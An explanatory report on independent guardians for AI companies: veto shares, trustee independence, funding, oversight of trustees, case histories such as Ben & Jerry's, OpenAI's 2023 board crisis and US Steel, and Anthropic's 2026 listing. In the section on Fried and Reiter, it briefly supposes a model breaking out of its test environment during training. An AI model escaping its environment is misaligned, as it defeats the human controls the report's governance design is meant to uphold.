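The study's main limitation for an AI guardian is that it measured profit. A distant board can read profit from the accounts, but it can't judge how dangerous a model is so easily. Distance could therefore help trustees resist managers while making it harder for them to tell which decisions they should oppose.

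The history of Danish savings banks is closer to a guardian's work because it concerns excessive risk. After a 1988 change in the law, some savings associations became companies controlled by foundations. The law required more than half of each foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Of 17 such banks, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking too much risk. Critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011, after seeing early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research. These banks had long been mediocre, so shared directors were probably not the only cause of their problems.

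A guardian can get most of the benefit of a director who sits on both boards from a non-voting observer, like the one OpenAI's foundation has. Unlike a director, the observer never has to defend having voted for managers' plans.

### Friends and experts

Even if nobody sits on both boards, trustees and managers may know each other well. Few people understand advanced AI, and many of them have worked together, so a trustee who blocks a model may have to face the people who built it at conferences. Managers can also use frequent contact to win trustees over before making a formal request. The guardian should log these contacts and set aside part of each meeting for trustees alone. Trustees could also take turns arguing against whatever the majority favours.

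The guardian's own engineers reduce its reliance on the company's expertise, but they face the same pressures as trustees. About a third of the Danish foundations had their own chief executive, and those foundations' companies were less profitable than the others. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that somebody who deals with a company full time may come to identify with it. An engineer who reads the AI company's training logs every day could easily do the same. The guardian could move its engineers to other work every three years, such as testing rival models, although newcomers will miss things their predecessors would have noticed.

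### Where the money comes from

Suppose the guardian needs $20 million a year for trustees, engineers and outside tests. The money could come from an endowment, donations or a fee paid by the company.

The founders could give the guardian an endowment at the start. If investments earn 4% a year above inflation, $500 million would cover a budget of $20 million a year indefinitely. Nobody could then cut the guardian's income to punish it for a refusal, but it would depend on its investments and on the founders' first estimate of its costs. If testing became more expensive and the budget doubled to $40 million, the money would run out in about 18 years. The founders should give cash, because an endowment of company shares would make the guardian richer whenever it approved a profitable model. The endowment's managers should also avoid ordinary stock-market funds that own AI companies.

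With a fixed fee, the founders would not have to raise $500 million. The company would promise $20 million a year, rising with inflation, in a contract it could not change without the guardian's consent. The guardian would depend on the company's survival, and trustees might hesitate to refuse a model if a refusal could bankrupt the company. The company could also retaliate by paying late. To prevent this, it should pay three years' fees into an account in advance and top it up every year. The fee should not rise with revenue, since that would give the guardian a claim much like a share of the profits. A charge for each request would be no better, because trustees could raise their income by demanding more reviews.

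Outside donors would free the guardian from relying on the company for money but could make it depend on their opinions. A donor might stop giving after a decision they dislike, such as an approval if they fear AI or a veto if they own shares in the company. If no donor may provide more than a tenth of the budget, the guardian needs at least ten donors, and its trustees will spend a lot of time raising money.

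The best arrangement is probably for an endowment to pay the guardian's salaries and for the company to pay a fixed fee for testing. The company could delay tests by withholding the fee, but the charter would then require it to delay its release as well.

### Who watches the guardian

The more independent the trustees are, the harder it is to correct them. They may be lazy, dishonest or wrong, and people may lose jobs or go without a useful medicine as a result.

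A court should be able to remove a trustee for a short list of reasons, such as taking a bribe, hiding a financial interest, leaking secrets or repeatedly missing meetings. The enforcer or the company could bring the case. A decision that turned out badly should not be grounds for removal, since managers could then threaten trustees with dismissal after every refusal. As a result, a careless trustee who broke no rule would stay until the end of the term.

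Publishing the guardian's reasons helps outsiders notice that kind of failure. Before Anthropic's listing, loops pointed out that the trust did not have to make any public filings about itself. The invented company's guardian should at least report each year on the requests it received, how each trustee voted, how long decisions took and who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest.

A foundation authority or attorney general can check for misconduct but will rarely correct poor judgment. Danish foundations must send their regulator audited accounts that disclose any deals involving a conflict of interest. Hansmann and Thomsen report that very few cases of directors enriching themselves through such deals have come to light. But the regulator cannot interfere in business decisions and may replace directors only for gross violations. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent replacement,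 at a foundation set up to avoid paying creditors. An American attorney general who supervises a charity has similar reasons to act on theft sooner than on a disputed safety test.

The last resort is an override by a supermajority of shareholders, who would usually profit from the releases the guardian blocks. In the invented company, founders hold 45% of the votes, investors 40% and employees 15%. A 75% vote could not pass without the founders and more than a third of the investors' votes. Even a unanimous vote, though, would not show that the trustees were wrong if their refusal was costing every shareholder money. An easy override would also invite the complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not shown its trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

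An override is safer if it also needs the consent of people who have no money at stake. For example, 75% of shareholders could ask the five appointing institutions to replace the trustees, and three of the institutions would have to agree. The new trustees would take office after six months, and their predecessors' refusals would stand until the new trustees reviewed them. Shareholders could therefore remove incompetent trustees, but not quickly enough to save a particular product launch the trustees had blocked.

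### A checklist for any guardian

Another contract can take back the independence that a guardian's founding document grants, so reading that document alone is not enough. In Anthropic's October 2026 filing, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares owned by two charities. Before the filing, loops had also noticed signs of an unpublished voting agreement that might have limited which directors the trust could appoint.

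A bad answer to any of the first three questions is reason enough to doubt a guardian's independence. The guardian can fix most of the other problems without changing who controls it.

| Question | Where to look | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Who fills an empty seat?** | Founding document | The company, its founders or its investors |
| **2. Who can dismiss a trustee, and why?** | Founding document | Anyone in the company, without giving a reason |
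| **3. Who can override a decision?** | Charter and founding document | People who would profit from the override, acting alone |
| **4. How many trustees can change in a year?** | Terms of office and recent departures | A majority |
| **5. How long could the guardian work if the company stopped paying?** | Its accounts | Less than a year |
| **6. Which interests must trustees declare?** | Conflict rules | Only shares they own directly |
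| **7. Where do former trustees work?** | Company announcements | At the company or one of its large investors |
| **8. Who tests the models?** | Written reasons for decisions | Only the company |
| **9. Has a plan ever changed because of the guardian?** | Yearly reports | Never, or nobody can tell |
| **10. Who can sue if trustees neglect their purpose?** | Founding document and state law | Only the trustees and the company |
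| **11. Has the guardian promised its votes to anyone?** | Proxies, voting agreements and shareholder agreements | Yes, or the agreements are secret |

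## What happened when guardians said no

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a guardian has changed a company's plans, because most disagreements stay private. At Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, US Steel, Reuters and Hershey, the guardians' decisions became public. Their histories show how owners, managers and staff react when somebody uses a power similar to a foundation's veto over AI models, though none of these companies had that exact arrangement.

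### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to look after the ice-cream maker's social mission and brand. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the nine asked it to. Unilever kept every power it had not expressly given away, including the choice of chief executive.

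The board could also veto the chief executive's decisions to introduce a product, change product standards, approve marketing or license the trademark, if most directors reasonably judged that the step would damage the brand's integrity. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, said the board would be permanent. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from the board's side of a later lawsuit.

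For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the licence for Israel and the territories since the late 1980s, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that line against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Israeli law forbids a company that sells in Israel from refusing customers because of where they live, so Ben & Jerry's probably could not stop sales in the territories without leaving Israel too.

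Fried and Reiter argue that the decision fell outside the board's purpose, because the company's listed priorities were matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and farming, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles committed the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and a director could reasonably have thought this covered the territories.

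Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever shares, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued within days. The merger agreement had said that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's could get an injunction, but in August a federal judge refused one because the directors had not shown such damage. The two sides settled that December. Under the settlement, which they amended in 2023, Unilever promised $5 million to humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers.

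In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again, saying that the company had blocked its statements on Gaza and withheld some of the promised money. Unilever denied censoring it. In June 2025 Unilever stopped its payments of about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. That December it spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. New bylaws limited directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Unilever calls this a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

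On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf because the agreement listed all their powers and did not include that one (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). They may still sue in their own names over missed payments and challenge the new rules on who can serve (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

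Five days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. By December the old foundation was preparing to close and the lawsuit continued. But the brand's sales had grown 9% over the year (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The founders want to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

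Soiefer was wrong about the timing, partly because of how the agreement was drafted. The veto restrained the subsidiary's chief executive, but Unilever itself arranged the transfer to Zinger. The directors were part of the company whose rights they wanted to enforce, so they needed the power to sue in its name, which the agreement had not given them. A separate foundation with its own share could have sued in its own right. It could also have blocked new rules about its trustees if the charter had required its consent to them. A guardian with its own money would have been harder to punish. The directors say in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) that Unilever froze their pay after the dispute over the sale to Zinger.

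The two sides disagreed about what the mission meant, so better drafting would not have prevented the quarrel. But a list of specific harms, like the one in the purpose clause suggested earlier for an AI guardian, would have settled sooner whether the territories fell within the board's remit.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's guardians, the board of its nonprofit, had much more power than the directors at Ben & Jerry's. They fully controlled the commercial company and could dismiss its chief executive at any time. Investors had accepted this in writing, and the company had told them it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

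On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the commercial company, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When a senior manager told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On November 19 the board appointed another interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist,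 signed it even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman.

On November 22 the board gave in. Altman got his job back, and of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief, both with a reputation for caring about safety, later left to start rival companies.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. Stokel-Walker writes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead of safety concerns. OpenAI's new board had commissioned that review, and the company published only a summary. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that some directors feared Altman was selling products too quickly and telling them too little. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with a director, Helen Toner, over a paper in which she criticised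 OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

The explanations based on distrust and on safety overlap, because a board judging whether products are safe depends on what the chief executive tells it. Directors who stop trusting him have a safety problem even if no particular model alarms them. But the directors never publicly identified a dangerous model or a broken safety rule, so employees were choosing between a popular leader and an accusation they could not check.

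If the board had been required to give written reasons, it might have explained itself better or realized that its case was weak. Before acting, the directors also needed a successor who had agreed to serve and some support among senior staff. OpenAI had licensed much of its technology to Microsoft, so employees who moved there could have continued similar work. If such a licence had needed the board's consent, the employees' threat to leave would have been weaker.

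### A refusal and a dismissal

Dismissing a chief executive works only if hundreds of employees agree to work for a successor. OpenAI's employees would not, and the board could not make them. A veto needs much less cooperation. If the board had instead vetoed the release of one model, the model would have stayed on the company's servers, and everyone would have kept the same job and the same boss. Anyone who wanted a different result would have had to persuade the board or break the charter.

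Employees can also resist a veto by threatening to leave. Fried and Reiter expect guardians to hesitate to block AI projects because key engineers could take the work to another company or start their own. Those engineers would have to leave behind the model's weights, the computers and probably some of their pay, and a delayed launch would unite staff less than a leader's dismissal. But if a guardian refused every important model, staying would eventually mean giving up their careers, and the threat to leave would become serious.

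The length of the refusal therefore matters. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve safeguards, according to Brady. This shows that a leading developer thinks it can stop for that long, but because managers made the decision themselves, it does not show whether employees would accept the same delay from outsiders.

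A veto would not have solved every problem the OpenAI board thought it had. If Altman was withholding information, a guardian could have refused consent until it received a complete file, but he would still have run the company. Somebody needs the power to dismiss a dishonest chief executive, and the company's directors are better suited to hold it than a guardian because they can prepare for the change and deal with staff afterwards.

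### The government's share in US Steel

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion. The American government approved the takeover on national-security conditions and received a single golden share with no claim on dividends. The charter requires consent before the company:

- cuts or delays about $11 billion of investment promised by 2028;
- moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changes its name or leaves the United States as its legal home;
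- moves production or jobs abroad;
- closes or idles plants before set dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages;
- makes certain acquisitions or changes in where it buys raw materials.

While Donald Trump is president, the charter gives the right of consent to him by name or to someone he designates. After that, the right passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The government also appoints one director.

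The first known test of the golden share came within three months. US Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November 2025. It would keep paying about 800 people, which let it argue that it was not closing the plant. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. US Steel reversed its decision in September 2025, and in December it announced that it would also restart a blast furnace at the site, citing customer demand.

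The guardian won without a court case or even a formal refusal. Some of this would also apply to a foundation. The list of reserved matters contains dates and sums that both sides can check. Managers also gave way before they had acted, when it was still easy to stop. Their plan to pay workers at a plant with no work resembles an AI company's claim that a new model is only an update, because in both cases managers test the wording of a reserved matter. A clearer definition of "idle" would have removed the ambiguity.

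The president can also change steel tariffs, and his administration awards contracts and enforces environmental rules, so a company that defied him over one plant could expect trouble elsewhere. A foundation has only its share and the courts, so its threats are less frightening. Its motives may also be less mixed, because a president may want to save jobs in a particular state before an election. Written reasons would have helped the public judge whether the government was protecting national security or a local employer. Giving the power to an office instead of a named person would have made it look less like a personal favour.

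### Reuters and Hershey

In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, wanted to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business. To allow this, the trustees of the Reuters Founders Share would have to relax their 15% limit on shareholdings, which they had refused to do for earlier bidders.

The trustees agreed to exempt Woodbridge from the limit for as long as the family controlled it. In return, Woodbridge promised to vote as the trustees directed on anything they thought threatened Reuters' principles. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that principles would mean little if Reuters became too weak to survive. Shareholders and regulators approved the deal, which closed in April 2008, and the Founders Share is still in place.

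The trustees waived the 15% limit for the one shareholder large enough to control the company, so a critic could say they failed at their main task. A defender could answer that the limit was only a means of protecting independent news, and that the trustees exchanged it for a direct promise from the new owner. The case at least shows that a buyer may make concessions to get a guardian's consent. The trustees' decision would be easier to judge if the founding documents had said when they could waive the limit. Without such a test, Reuters' need for money may have influenced them more than it should have.

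At Hershey, the guardian wanted to sell the company and others stopped it. The guardian, a charitable trust that funds a school, controlled about 77% of the chocolate maker's votes in 2002. Its trustees decided to seek a buyer because most of the school's wealth depended on one company. Employees and townspeople protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court, where a judge temporarily barred the sale. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, but in September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject the offer and end the search. Most of the trustees who had supported a sale soon left the board.

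The refusal stood, and the trust still controls Hershey. But the trustees refused only after outside pressure, and their decision kept a local employer independent while it may have left the children the trust serves worse off. If the trust's founder had stated whether the trustees could sell, and how much weight to give the town, the attorney general would have had less room to settle those questions politically. A charity's outside supervisor makes a guardian harder to capture, but it can also impose its own aims.

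### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians

People usually worry that a guardian will do too little, because founders, investors and employees all want growth. Fried, a Harvard law professor, and his co-author Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that a guardian can also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and their pay can't be tied to success at a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. They can therefore take large risks with other people's money without having to show that their plan will work.

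Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They think this happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of their ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, but Avi Zinger, the Israeli licensee whose licence was expiring, ended up with permanent rights. OpenAI's directors wanted a safer company, but they nearly destroyed it when they fired Sam Altman. He then returned, and several safety-minded people left.

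The paper concludes from this that investors should be able to remove guardians by a large majority. It interprets Anthropic's arrangement as allowing this. The paper appeared in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing left outside investors unable to exercise any such power on their own.

If only one or two AI companies have guardians, others can take up whatever those guardians reject, so the public gains little. This is a strong objection to vetoing a product that a rival is about to sell, but a weaker one to vetoing work that is dangerous inside the company. If a model might break out of its test environment, stopping the training run prevents that particular accident whatever competitors do.

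### The loss figures

Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost "billions of dollars" of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Gioino (2026) gives larger losses in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, an article based partly on an interview with Fried. The main losses cited may have had causes other than the dispute.

| Reported loss | Check | Other explanation |
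|---|---|---|
| **Almost $10 billion in July 2021** (Fried and Reiter) | A 6% fall in a company worth $150 billion is $9 billion | Unilever published disappointing results three days after the boycott announcement, and the headline of the article they cite blames commodity prices |
| **8% in the first week** (Gioino) | About $12 billion on the same base | The same results came out that week |
| **$20–26 billion over the following months** (Gioino) | 13–17% of $150 billion, though the article also gives a fall of more than a fifth | Costs kept rising, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to Unilever's failed bid for a GSK business |
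| **Almost $1 billion of shares sold by state pension funds** (Gioino) | Less than 1% of the company | Other investors bought the shares, so the sales did not destroy $1 billion |

There is a similar problem with the evidence about the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope. The headline that Fried and Reiter cite for it mentions the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor but does not mention ice cream.

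The boycott still hurt Unilever, which faced lawsuits in two countries, lost some shareholders and promised about $25 million in the settlement. A fair estimate of the market loss would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies before its results came out, but Fried and Reiter do not offer one. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though he does not say for which side.

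### How strong the argument is

Two failures in two cases prove little. Even if guardians like these failed only 22% of the time, both would fail about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Fried and Reiter acknowledge that only two companies have had guardians whom investors could not remove. They count Ben & Jerry's as one of the failures, though its board worked with Unilever for about two decades before the relationship broke down publicly.

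The choice of cases also matters. The cases leave out Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them mostly want the company to make money. That is reasonable, but leaving out Reuters is harder to justify. Its trustees could block a lucrative takeover bid to keep its news independent, and they used that power for years without wrecking the company.

Both failures involved more than refusing to let a company do something new. OpenAI's board dismissed a chief executive. The decision at Ben & Jerry's was closer to a plain refusal, because renewing a licence needs approval and the board had a veto over licensing. But it would have ended a business more than thirty years old, and the board announced it publicly before agreeing with Unilever on what would follow. A guardian that withholds consent for an unreleased model takes nothing away from existing customers.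 Investors may still lose a great deal of money, so this argument answers the charge of recklessness better than the charge of expense.

Guardians can also succeed without leaving much public record. The Ben & Jerry's directors say that in 2008 they blocked the chief executive's proposal to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. They also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These claims come from their own lawsuits, and Unilever's account may differ. Still, managers who expect a refusal will often drop a plan before they ask, and this goes unreported. But a lack of reported refusals can also mean that trustees approve everything.

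Whether guardians defeated their own missions depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the Ben & Jerry's board had done nothing, Zinger would probably have renewed the licence and kept selling in the territories. The boycott made his position permanent, but it also lost him the English trademarks and won money for Palestinian farmers, some of which is still in dispute. By the board's own standards, the boycott failed but brought some compensation, so it did not clearly achieve the opposite of what the board wanted.

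The comparison is harder at OpenAI because safety-minded staff might have left anyway, and nobody knows how the company would have behaved under another chief executive. But the directors did lose their seats and their influence over later models. Fried and Reiter are right on the narrower point that guardians who use a power they cannot sustain may end up with no power, even if their original worry was sound.

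## What a guardian costs investors, and how guarded companies perform

Even a guardian that never oversteps costs money, because some of the models it blocks would have been profitable. Investors can allow for this by paying less for shares in a guarded company, and any such discount reflects what they expect the guardian to cost.

### How an investor prices a veto

An investor can estimate the discount by multiplying the chance of a costly refusal, p, by the fraction of the company's value that the refusal would destroy, L:

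discount = p × L

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the invented AI company's guardian will refuse something important, and that the refusal would cut the company's value by 30%. The discount is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, so a share that would be worth $100 without the veto is worth $98.50.

A 30% loss from one refusal is large. The 90-day delay in the earlier example cost $4.5 billion, which is only 3% of the value of a $150 billion company. To lose 30%, the company would probably have to miss a whole generation of models and lose customers permanently. But the guardian makes more than one decision. If it reviews two large training runs a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of such a refusal, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even if only the first refusal did any damage, the discount would be about 12%.

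An investor who buys at a discount that covers the veto's expected cost loses nothing on average. The cost falls on the founders and earlier shareholders, because the company gets less for each new share it sells. Shares that would have raised $10 billion without the veto raise $9.85 billion at a discount of 1.5%.

The formula leaves out the money a veto can save. If the guardian removes a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy three quarters of the company's value, the veto is worth 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5% of that value, which cancels the discount. Insurance is a poor substitute, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers' trust also has value. A bank may prefer a model that somebody outside the company has checked, though it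 is hard to say how much more the bank would pay.

Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If a model did $200 billion of damage and its developer was worth $50 billion, most of the loss would fall on other people, and the developer's share price would not reflect that part. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. Because other people can bear such losses, a guardian can be worth having even if it lowers the share price. Some investors might agree, since a pension fund with shares across the whole economy would bear much of the wider damage through its other holdings.

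A large discount would give a company a reason to get rid of its guardian. Jesse Fried, the law professor who criticised guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's structure might prevent it from going public at a reasonable valuation. In that case, he said, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

### How foundation-owned companies have done

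No AI company has had a veto share long enough to show whether the discount is justified. The closest long-term evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control some of the country's largest companies. Standard economic theory predicts that these companies will do badly, because the people who control them don't get rich when they do well.

Steen Thomsen, a Danish economist who co-wrote the research on managerial distance, tested that prediction in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996). He found that, among Denmark's largest companies, foundation-owned firms did no worse in profitability or growth than firms owned by families or by many small investors. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange also did no worse in accounting profits, market value, or share returns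 adjusted for risk.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared how far ahead foundation-owned companies and other Danish companies seemed to plan. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of steward-ownership often quote a version of the survival result in which 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with 10% of others.

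That gap probably exaggerates what foundations achieve. Founders usually give a company to a foundation late in life, after the business has succeeded, so companies that fail early are rarely counted as foundation-owned. Suppose ownership has no effect on survival, and 20% of all companies reach the age of 30 and 10% reach 40. Half of the companies that reach 30 will then reach 40. If foundations receive their companies when the companies are 30 years old, half of the foundation-owned companies will reach 40, compared with 10% of all companies. A fairer test would match each foundation-owned company with one of the same age, size and industry that had no foundation owner at the time of the gift, and follow both from then on.

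The results on profit have a similar problem. Successful founders have more to give away, so their companies may have been more profitable before a foundation took control. But the results still count against the prediction that foundation-controlled companies must decline without a profit-seeking owner. If that were true, decades of foundation control should have erased most of any early advantage.

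### How far the Danish results apply

Danish foundations usually hold most of the votes and a large financial stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has about 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk and 28% of its capital. In October 2025, after the company lost ground in the weight-loss drug market, a disagreement with the foundation led the chair and six other directors to leave. The foundation wanted a stronger business, partly because its own income depends on how well the company does.

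A guardian that holds only a veto share could not have done this and would have had no financial reason to try. The Danish evidence is therefore of little use for judging whether such a guardian would help a company's profits, but it does suggest that investors can do well alongside a controlling body that has aims besides their own.

The low borrowing of foundation-owned companies may not carry over to companies with a veto holder either. A foundation whose wealth depends on one company has good reason to keep that company's debt low. A veto holder has no such stake, and it has no say over borrowing unless the charter requires its consent. A company with a veto holder can issue shares more easily, because new shares do not weaken the veto, whereas a foundation that wants to keep its majority may resist issuing them. That resistance would be a serious handicap in AI, where developers need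 enormous sums.

Outside investors also accept very little control in American companies with more than one class of share. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that such companies made up about 10% of listings over the 45 years before 2025. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed had more than one class. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points.

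Unequal votes may not have caused the difference. Founders can insist on keeping control when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies are the most likely to have two classes of stock. These founders also own a great deal of stock. Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offer price. A foolish refusal would cost them a fortune even after they give most of that wealth away, but would cost the trustees nothing. Ritter's figures show that investors have often done well without control, but not that they would do well under people with no money at stake.

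### Anthropic's listing as market evidence

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was the first time public investors could price an AI developer whose board majority comes from a body with no claim on profits. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*), but demand was strong enough to charge $83. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) called this a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*).

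The prospectus warned buyers about the governance on its opening page, which calls Anthropic's structure "novel" and sets out its duties as a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills 2026) counts more than 90 pages of risk factors. In one of them, Anthropic says its success depends on building the best models, whose abilities may then "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety, which would have reassured anyone worried about an expensive refusal.

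Before the IPO, analysts disagreed about how much the structure would matter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but said the prospectus could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. PitchBook did not yet know, among other things, whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its status. Both happened, and the shares still sold above the planned range, so any discount was too small to put buyers off.

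We can't tell from the price whether investors discounted the shares because of the trust, or by how much, because there is no company with the same models and customers but no trust to compare Anthropic with. Altoona Mirror's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) attributes the high price to enthusiasm for AI stocks in general. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) points to bad news, including the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier and political opposition to data centers, and notes that people had once expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

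A 1.5% discount on these shares would be about $1.25, which is small compared with the price swings. The prices in the table come from Compton, Zinner and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

| Moment | Price | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| **Top of the planned range** | $78.00 | |
| **Offer price, November 18** | $83.00 | +6% |
| **First trade, November 19** | $111.50 | +34% |
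| **Close, November 19** | $97.17 | −13% |
| **Close, November 20** | $88.91 | −9% |

The trust did not change in those three days. Most of the first day's fall came within half an hour, and it was more than ten times as large as the discount.

Some of the buyers also had their own reasons to invest. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by the same amount. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Suppliers like these may care more about keeping a customer than about who elects its directors.

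Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. Investors would apply no discount if they thought the trust would never stop anything, or if they thought it would prevent a disaster. The share price also reflects the founders' control, which began with the same listing, and the trust holds no veto share. Better evidence would come from a listed company that added or removed a veto when nothing else was happening. Researchers could then compare the change in its share price with its rivals' on the day of the announcement.

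### If one company stops and its rivals do not

In the pricing formula, the loss from a refusal is large mainly because of competitors. If a rival releases a similar model a month later, customers and engineers can move to that rival. The public then faces much the same danger, possibly from a less careful developer, and the guarded company has less money for safety research and less influence when governments write rules.

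Anthropic appears to accept much of this argument. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A month later, though, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's earlier promises had weakened as it grew. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits in its scaling policy with looser ones. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing does not prove that investors wanted the change, since sales were growing fast anyway. But managers could not have dropped a veto in the charter so easily.

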